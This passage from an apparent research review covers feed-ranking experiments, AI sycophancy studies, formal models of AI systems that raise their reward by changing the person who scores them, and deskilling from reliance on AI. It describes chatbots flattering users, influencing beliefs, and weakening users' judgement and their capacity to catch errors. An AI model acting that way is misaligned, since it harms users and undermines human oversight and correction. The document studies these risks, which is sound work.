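A change can also persist in the recommender system, even if users do nothing to preserve it. In spring 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to discourage late-night viewing, in which 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos telling viewers to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the experiment that the platform built around the campaign.

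For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform added a bonus to the sleep reminders' usual ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m.:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here f is the usual score and b is the bonus, which stopped once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues studied 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment users and 2.3% of the control users received a reminder.

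The treatment group used the app 14.75% more during those late-night hours than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, although the difference in total use disappeared after about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed user preferences that the recommender system had not been able to learn by itself. Suppose the system underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos. It rarely shows her any, so it gets little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign puts a celebrity video in her feed at two in the morning, and she watches the whole clip. The system raises its estimate and starts showing her related videos, which keep her up later.

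Several results fit this account. The treatment group's feeds changed for weeks after the bonus ended, and the categories that gained most tended to be ones celebrity fans already watched. People who never opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. showed no effect. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, also showed no effect.

Other results are less clear. Games videos gained almost 4% in their share of recommendations over the following eight weeks, while celebrity entertainment gained only about 0.6%. Luo and colleagues expected the system to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were largest for those users, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers could not observe the system's learning directly and acknowledge that the videos might instead have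 made people more attached to the platform.

Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign increased use, whatever the mechanism. The experiment does not show how much harm the extra use did, because Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being. Some users may simply have received videos they liked better.

The experiment shows that correction can fail at its last step, when people have agreed on a remedy and put it into effect. Staff who counted only the reminders they had shown could have called the campaign a success. They would have needed a control group to discover that it had the opposite of its intended effect.

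### Whether people want what the ranking shows them

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users about individual posts to test whether a feed that holds people's attention gives them what they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together, with no indication of which set a post came from.

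The ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) than the chronological posts. People felt worse about those opponents after reading them (0.17 SD). Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall when asked whether they wanted to see more like them (0.06 SD), but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological political posts (0.18 SD).

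Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed, yet for political posts the ranking was worse at choosing what they said they wanted. This comes close to a direct measurement of a value error. For other posts, engagement seems to have been a reasonable proxy for what people wanted.

A ranking based on stated preferences would also have problems. Milli and colleagues had about twenty posts for each reader and selected the ten that the reader most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out posts from political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

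What people say they want after reading a post also differs somewhat from what they would want on reflection. Someone might enjoy an attack on his opponents and ask for more, but regret a year later how contemptuous of them he has become. The study looked at a single point in time, so it could not show whether that happens. If ranking had already influenced whom participants followed, as it did on X, it also affected the chronological posts, and the comparison may understate its effects.

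### Whether a different ranking can undo the effect

Researchers have since used browser extensions to reorder users' feeds without the platforms' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025).

A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties, and flagged posts that had at least four. In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In another, it added more flagged posts to the feed. Each experiment had its own control group and lasted ten days, and the extension changed the feed only in the last seven.

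Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer flagged posts raised their ratings by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered them by 2.48. Each result narrowly reached statistical significance, but they are more convincing together because they point in opposite directions, as expected if the posts are the cause. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

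These results are compatible with those of Gauthier and colleagues, who found no effect on affective polarisation, because a ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents even if turning it off does not. Switching between X's two feeds does not isolate hostile content, because a chronological feed can contain plenty of hostile posts from accounts that the user follows. Piccardi's extension, by contrast, removed nearly all of the posts it targeted.

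The effect on emotions seems to have been brief. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues did not follow participants long enough to find out whether the change in warmth lasted. It did appear within a week, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that at least some of the hostility people pick up from feeds can still change.

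*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, which ran for six months around the 2024 election. It compared the usual ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives, three of which started late. One alternative promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. The analysis covered 9,386 people who had a browser extension on their desktop computers.

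On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The alternatives had no significant effect on well-being or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

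The effects on use were small and mixed. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Companies may therefore sometimes be able to make a feed less divisive without losing much engagement. This weakens one explanation for lock-in, although Facebook's managers evidently feared a larger loss in 2020.

A better ranking helped a little and had few drawbacks, but the extension could not change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people would share fewer hostile posts and politicians would have less reason to write them. The reports from Poland and Spain make that plausible, but no experiment has yet measured it.

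### What would settle the question

Researchers studying the effects of ranking over several years would do best to start with people who have not yet used a ranked feed. A platform could randomly assign new users to a ranked or a chronological feed at sign-up and keep them there. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would again take about 6,400 people per group at the end. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension but only 3,739 answered the final survey. If about one in five stayed in the new study, it would have to begin with 32,000 people per group.

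The researchers would also need to survey people who left the platform. More people might quit chronological feeds because they are less engaging, so comparing only those who stayed could be misleading.

A shorter experiment could test whether the effects on X really persist. Researchers would switch ranking on for people who had used a chronological feed, wait seven weeks and then randomly divide them into three groups:

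- The first keeps the ranked feed.
- The second returns to the chronological feed and keeps every account it has followed.
- The third also returns to the chronological feed, but stops following the accounts it added during the seven weeks.

If Gauthier and colleagues are right, opinions should persist in the second group and drift back in the third. If they drift back in both, the effect of ranking is easier to reverse than it looks. If they persist even in the third group, people have kept the opinions after they stopped seeing the accounts that may have encouraged them, and changing the feed would not be enough to undo the influence.

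Neither experiment would capture what ranking does to publishers, politicians and friends. For that, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole communities and compare them with others. This takes many more people, because residents of the same town tend to resemble each other. If each town contributes m people and the correlation between residents' outcomes is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of

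1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.01 between people in the same town, the required sample is about 11 times larger. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would then take about 70,000 people, or 70 towns, in each group. A large platform could manage that easily, but national politicians and publishers might not change their behaviour for 70 towns. Testing their response might require changing the ranking in whole countries at different times, which makes it harder to rule out other causes.

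The platform would have to record every change to its ranking during these experiments, including emergency measures, so that nobody discovers one afterwards. Researchers would also have to measure more than politics, and could ask about sleep, loneliness and time with friends. They could also tell participants how the ranking had affected their feeds before asking whether they were happy with the result.

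If neither new users of ranked feeds nor towns where everyone had one were worse off after three years, it would be hard to argue that the feeds do serious lasting harm. If they were worse off and did not recover in the year after the ranking stopped, pessimists would have an example of lasting harm, which they currently lack.

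## Whether AI changes the preferences and beliefs used to judge it

Correction-based safety relies on people to notice when an AI system is bad for them. Companies survey their users, read complaints and count how many leave. These methods work only if people would judge a harmful system differently from a harmless one. If using a system changes what people want or believe, a harmful one may become as popular as a harmless one, in which case its users' approval is no evidence that it is safe.

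Suppose someone thinks a new chatbot is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and that 90% of users would approve of a harmless one. If only 30% would approve of a harmful one, a single user's approval should raise the probability that the chatbot is harmless from 50% to 75%. But if a harmful chatbot wins over enough users that 85% approve, a single user's approval should raise it only to 51%. A larger survey would then help only if someone knew, to within a few percentage points, how popular a harmless chatbot would be.

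AI's influence on people's preferences and beliefs would prevent its errors from being corrected only if the influence lasts and stops people from objecting to harm they would otherwise object to. There is good evidence that AI influences people, some evidence that the influence lasts, and very little evidence that it stops people from objecting.

### An AI that can change the person scoring it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. In the usual version, the reward function never changes.

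Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which covers any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how the person evaluates the AI's actions. The reward for an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′ is then R_θ(s, a, s′). The AI's action can affect the next θ as well as the next state, according to the probabilities

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

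The AI can therefore get a higher score either by improving the world or by changing the person who gives the score.

In their main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Here is a version with invented numbers. Each evening, an app shows Bob either ordinary news or conspiracy videos. An evening of videos makes him a believer by the next day, and an evening of ordinary news changes him back. Bob rates an evening as follows:

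| | Ordinary news | Conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 2 | −3 |
| Bob as a believer | 0 | 6 |

Over two evenings, the best plan depends on whose ratings the AI maximises:

| Ratings the AI maximises | News on both evenings | Videos on both evenings | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's ratings as he is now | 4 | −6 | News |
| Bob's ratings at the time | 4 | 3 | News |
| Bob's ratings afterwards | 4 | 12 | Videos |
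| The average of both versions of Bob | 2 | 3 | Videos |

Showing one evening of each never scores highest. If the AI maximises Bob's ratings at the time, he rates the videos −3 on the first evening, when he dislikes them, and 6 on the second, when he has become a believer. If it maximises his ratings afterwards, he is already a believer and gives both evenings a 6, including the one he disliked.

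Averaging favours whichever version of Bob feels more strongly. It also gives the believer a vote on the news plan, under which he never exists. If only the versions of Bob who exist under a plan can vote on it, the news plan scores 4 and the videos score 3, so the answer changes again.

How far ahead the AI plans also matters. Over three evenings, Bob's ratings at the time add up to 6 for the news and 9 for the videos, so the AI now does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which the person can change once but cannot change back. An AI that maximises ratings at the time and plans far enough ahead will change the person if it can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than from the original one.

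### Why common training methods reward influence

Some recommender systems learn to maximise total engagement over many visits. Carroll and colleagues compare this to maximising a person's ratings at the time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training is often closer to maximising the person's ratings afterwards, because people rate a reply once they have read it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

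An AI that learns what a person wants at the start and sticks to that can still harm them. If Bob is already a believer when the developers ask him, the AI will keep him one. Asking him again every year may not help, since he will repeat that he wants the videos. The AI may also change people to give them what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate the life.

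A shorter planning horizon removes some incentives and creates others. If an AI maximised Bob's ratings at the time and planned only two evenings for him, it would have no reason to convert him. But an AI that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to show clickbait, which attracts a click now and makes users trust the service less later. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods.

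They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or prevents the AI from doing much good. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no AI. This rule protects Bob if he would see ordinary news without the AI, because he currently rates any plan with conspiracy videos lower. But it would also forbid a tutor from making a pupil love mathematics if the pupil would rather be left alone.

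The formal model does not distinguish between these cases. Bob's numbers could also describe piano practice, which he dislikes as a beginner but would love as a pianist. Many people would then want the AI to influence him. Someone still has to decide which preference shifts are bad, and none of the tests discussed earlier works in every case.

Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know what each version of a person would want and how the AI would change them. Real designers know much less. The examples are deliberately simple. They show that an objective can reward an AI for influencing people, but they don't show that any particular feed or chatbot has learned to do so. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

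### When people hear their own opinions back

An AI system can also influence a whole population at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that chatbots could entrench false beliefs by learning them from people and repeating them back. The paper uses "lock-in" for beliefs that become dominant and hard to change, whereas elsewhere the word refers to systems that people cannot easily give up.

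Qiu and colleagues think that people who treat a chatbot's answers as independent evidence can mistake their own views for confirmation, because developers train the chatbot on what people say. The same thing happens with a rumour when someone tells a friend, the friend passes it on, and a week later the first person hears it from a stranger and takes this as confirmation.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person takes a noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, giving more weight to whichever has the higher confidence. The AI then combines everyone's new estimates. To represent trust, the AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A value of 1 means counting the other's confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it.

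Now suppose everyone becomes one unit more confident for no good reason. The AI picks up λ₁ units from each of N − 1 people, and each person takes back λ₂ times the total. The groundless unit of confidence therefore returns as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If it returns larger than it left, it keeps growing. The condition for beliefs to lock in is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both trust values at 0.12, each unit of confidence returns as 1.44 units after one trip around the loop and grows to about 38 after ten. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they make up a shrinking share of the total, and the group becomes ever more certain of an estimate that rests mostly on its earliest measurements. With both values at 0.09, each unit returns as 0.81 and shrinks to about 0.12 after ten trips. New evidence then outweighs the recirculated confidence, and everyone converges on the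 truth.

Even a chatbot with 100 million users might not meet the condition, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, as Qiu and colleagues point out. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, so beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves.

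The theorem also leaves open how wrong the locked-in belief would be, because it shows only that the group will almost certainly fail to converge on the exact truth. In the model, people make independent measurement errors, which should largely cancel out in a big crowd, so the group could become stuck very close to the right answer. Outside the model, people often share the same mistakes, so their errors may not cancel out.

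Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum, for instance on whether population decline would be good for future generations. The same model played an expert who summarised all the opinions, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence about the topic. The simulation shows that the loop can operate through written arguments, but real people might be more stubborn or check other sources.

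### What changed after ChatGPT updates

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, recorded over a year on a separate website. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects dividing into narrower ones. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch containing both. If that branch usually contains most of the tree, people are talking about very different things. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

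Over the year, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the website switched to a new version of either model. Most other influences on what people talk about change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it.

On the researchers' main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward at all three updates they could study. For the last GPT-3.5 update, however, most of the alternative measures showed no significant change, and one suggested more diversity. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between them, all six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

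This is moderate evidence that the updates changed what people wrote. It covers only three dates, and something else could have happened around the same time. The evidence would be stronger if equally sharp bends were rare on days without an update.

The data do not show that a feedback loop was responsible. A new version can differ from the old one in skill, tone and willingness to discuss politics, as well as in its training data. If it refused more political questions, people would stop asking them, even if its developers had not trained it on any conversations. A company could isolate the loop's effect by training two versions that differ only in whether their training data include recent conversations, then randomly assigning users to them.

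Less varied messages also do not necessarily mean less varied beliefs. People might ask ChatGPT about fewer moral questions because they have started discussing them with friends. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend randomised experiments. The WildChat results are a reason to run them, but they do not show that anyone's beliefs became false or harder to change.

### Flattery and people's quarrels

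Experiments provide much better evidence that chatbots influence people. Many of them study sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) began by measuring how common it was, testing 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

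Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' behaviour about as often as commercial models did, and half to a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. A separate experiment with 804 people, who read a single reply about an imaginary dispute, found larger effects.

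People preferred the chatbot that had this effect. They rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An exploratory analysis suggests that they became less willing to make peace partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view.

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows how many apologies the chatbot prevented. They also compared two chatbots only with each other, so someone who consulted no chatbot might have been just as sure of being right. In their live experiment, they had no independent account of the quarrel, so some people who felt vindicated may have been right.

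### The strongest contrary result

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with a version instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without AI.

The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering on average 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less than the ordinary model did, but it did not push them significantly further apart than people who had no AI.

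Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something from the AI's facts and counterarguments and discount its flattery. On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. If experience made people easier to flatter, one would expect the opposite.

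On questions of taste or morality, people's choices could become more alike because their judgements are improving or simply because they are moving towards the model's opinions. The loop that Qiu and colleagues describe would also begin with this convergence. The ordinary model made people more confident in their decisions on both kinds of problem, including the kind where nobody could check whether the decisions had improved.

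The two studies are compatible. People may welcome flattery about a quarrel, because their self-image is involved, but discount it when considering a stranger's investment problem. The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with, since an ordinary chatbot could be worse than a deliberately impartial one and still be better than no advice.

The studies' results on what people prefer are also consistent with each other if people like some flattery but not too much. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic version of a model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared the ordinary model with 102 others from 17 companies. It was about as sycophantic as the average, and they found no sign that newer models were becoming more sycophantic. Competition may therefore keep flattery at its present level.

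Other research on confidence is mixed. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in three countries in which a chatbot slightly improved the accuracy of people's judgements and had no significant overall effect on their confidence. In India, confidence fell by 0.14 standard deviations, but this was one significant result among many null ones.

Flattery may do more damage when people can make progress only by discovering that they are wrong. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Many guess that the numbers must go up by two, test only sequences that fit this guess, and never discover that any rising sequence follows the rule. A chatbot that suggested more sequences that fit their guess would make them surer without bringing them closer to the answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects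 of Sycophantic AI* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots by comparing an ordinary GPT model with versions that confirm or challenge people's guesses in a rule-discovery task. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research on Wason's task as evidence that AI use may strengthen confirmation bias.

### How long the influence lasts

The clearest evidence of lasting influence comes from the conspiracy experiments, in which conversations with a chatbot still affected beliefs two months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports lasting effects on moral values. On X, people kept following accounts that the ranked feed had introduced them to. These findings come from single conversations or a few weeks with a feed, while the pessimistic argument is about years of daily use.

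Repeated conversations can also change whom people turn to for advice. In the three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people were more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among people who used a flattering chatbot than among those who used a neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted until the end of the trial, but nobody measured it after people stopped using the chatbot.

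The people who used the flattering chatbot did not spend less time with others, which matters for correction because friends can tell someone that a chatbot is giving bad advice. Their intellectual humility did not change either. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict or reduce how much they considered that person's perspective. These null results suggest that flattery affects some judgements without damaging judgement in general.

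Longer use could have different effects, but none of the randomised trials described so far tested more than about a month of chatbot use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but Li and colleagues point out that the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use. So lasting changes in what people want are still much less certain than lasting changes in particular beliefs.

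### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

Experiments usually tell people what to discuss. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what people do when left to themselves. They used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which the chatbot could weaken a user's own judgement:

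- It could give the user a distorted picture of reality, for example by confirming that colleagues are conspiring against him.
- It could make moral judgements for the user, such as declaring that her partner is toxic and she must leave.
- It could take over personal actions, such as writing every message in a romance, which the user then sends unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

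The users often invited this influence by asking the chatbot who was right, requesting scripts and coming back for the next instruction. The influence can still be harmful, but their requests make it harder to tell how much the chatbot added, because someone who already suspects a plot may seek agreement from a chatbot, a friend or an online forum. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not show whether people gradually lost the habit of deciding for themselves.

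The classifiers were also imprecise. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so rating a mild case as moderate counted as close.

Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, although the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Those cases received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

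The ratings were different when there were signs that something had actually gone wrong. Conversations still scored above average if the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average if the user seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that was not really theirs. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. They could see how the other person reacted, while people who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it.

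This is the most direct evidence that influence can prevent complaint, but it is weaker than it looks. The classifiers counted regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, so the conversations identified this way were bound to get worse ratings. They counted acceptance as a sign of a false belief, which selects for satisfied users. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more sceptical reply, or whether they would have complained without ever talking to Claude.

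Training alone may not correct the problem. Anthropic uses a preference model to predict which replies people will find helpful, honest and harmless. Sharma and colleagues used one such model to rate up to 32 possible replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Choosing the highest-rated replies barely changed how often the chatbot took over the user's judgement. The prompts were not typical of ordinary use, but developers evidently cannot assume that a standard preference model will make such replies less common.

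### Whether users stop objecting

People can recognise flattery when researchers ask them about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 SD more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. Users also object without being asked, as they did in 2025 when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o conspicuously flattering. These were obvious cases, however, and people who had become used to subtler flattery over several years might not notice it.

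Users who notice a harm might also blame the wrong thing for it. In the three-week trial, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They might blame their friends for this rather than the chatbot, so a company that surveyed them only about its product could easily miss the problem. In a separate experiment with 500 people who tried three chatbots, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to.

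The existing studies therefore show that people can approve of a system that influences them in questionable ways. To show that this influence stops people from complaining, researchers would have to find that people object less to the same harm because they have used the system. They would also have to distinguish people who can no longer see the harm from people who see it but think the benefits outweigh it.

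A company could test this with new users who agree to take part in a year-long trial:

1. Before they start, participants write down which changes in their lives would make them want to stop using the chatbot, such as losing touch with a close friend.
2. The company randomly gives them its usual chatbot or a less flattering version, while a third group agrees to use no chatbot.
3. After a year, everyone reads the same account of another user's life, which includes some of the losses they had listed, and the same set of conversations with planted faults. Researchers count how many people object to each.
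4. Everyone then spends a month without chatbots and repeats the test with new examples. Participants also see a record of how their own lives have changed and say whether they want to go on using the chatbot.

Giving everyone the same examples matters because the chatbots may harm some groups more than others. If researchers counted only ordinary complaints, a group might complain less because it had suffered less. To enforce the month off, they could use a browser extension like the one Zhao and colleagues used to block 36 addresses of AI services and record violations, but they would also need to cover phones.

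If 40% of people without a chatbot objected to a planted fault, researchers would need about 350 people per group to reliably detect a fall to 30% among chatbot users. Detecting a fall to 38% would take about 9,300 per group. A large company could recruit that many, and it should, because even a small fall could matter if it continued year after year.

If long-term users objected as often as everyone else, that would be strong evidence against the claim that a year of use stops people from complaining. If they objected less at first but as often as everyone else after the month off, companies could regularly ask people to take a break before judging the product. If they still objected less after the break, the researchers would explain how the chatbot had influenced them and ask again. Users who then approved, and could describe the losses accurately, might have decided that the chatbot was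 worth it. If they continued to overlook faults that people without a chatbot could see, developers could no longer rely on users' approval and would need judges who had not used the system.

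## Whether reliance on AI erodes the skill needed to catch its errors

People may want the right things and be ready to object to a harm, yet be unable to see it. Spotting a misread scan or a subtle fault in a program takes verification capacity. Once an AI system does the work, that capacity can decline for years without anyone noticing, because the results look good as long as the system performs well. If the system's performance later worsens, people may no longer have the skill to notice.

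Several randomised experiments show that people can learn less, at least over short periods, when AI gives them answers. There is less evidence that using AI makes experienced professionals lose skills, and the best-known studies have conflicting results. No experiment has yet randomly assigned professionals to work with or without AI for years and then tested how many of its errors they can catch.

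### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the work left to people in automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are badly suited to both jobs. They cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine work because something unusual has gone wrong, yet the operators get less practice than they did before automation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

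She also pointed out that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would not have. Their skills could hide the problem for a long time. Suppose 100 accountants learned their trade before their firm automated it, 5% of the staff leave each year, and their replacements never learn to work without the software. Even if the veterans forget nothing, only 60 of the 100 staff will be able to do the job by hand after ten years, and 21 after thirty. A manager who checked after five years would find that 77 still could, and would see little reason to worry.

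Experienced workers can also lose skills they leave to software. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants at one firm who had relied for years on software to keep track of fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and calculate how quickly they lost value. Neither the accountants nor their managers recognised how much skill had gone until the firm withdrew the software and the accountants struggled to do this work themselves. A case study of one firm cannot show how often this happens.

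AI companies' records have the same gap, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026). A company can see what people ask a chatbot and what it produces, but not whether they could have done the work alone. Fan describes an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their unsupervised results improved, but their results on supervised tests got worse. Other things may have changed in the same period, but anyone who looked only at the unsupervised results would have thought the students were learning more.

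### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI in late 2021. Some examinations were still done without AI after its introduction because the clinics were taking part in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others.

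*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Polish study | Norwegian study |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided examinations before AI | 795 | 1,753 |
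| Unaided examinations after AI | 648 | 1,521 |
| When the later ones took place | While doctors still used AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What doctors had to find | Any adenoma or cancer | A growth of at least 5 mm |
| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Success rate after AI | 22.4% | 30.0% |

The Polish result is striking because the doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. The fall of six percentage points in the detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not randomize exposure to AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Unrecorded differences could still matter, and for more than a third of patients the clinics did not know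 why a doctor had ordered the examination. Any change in staffing or workload between autumn and winter would also look like an effect of AI.

The doctors seem to have missed mostly less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed, at 0.062 per examination before AI and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are rare, so a study of this size could easily have failed to detect a modest change.

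Three months also seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have changed how they searched. A letter the journal published about the study cites eye-tracking research in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks might keep the habit when working without it. In the same exchange, Budzyń and his co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

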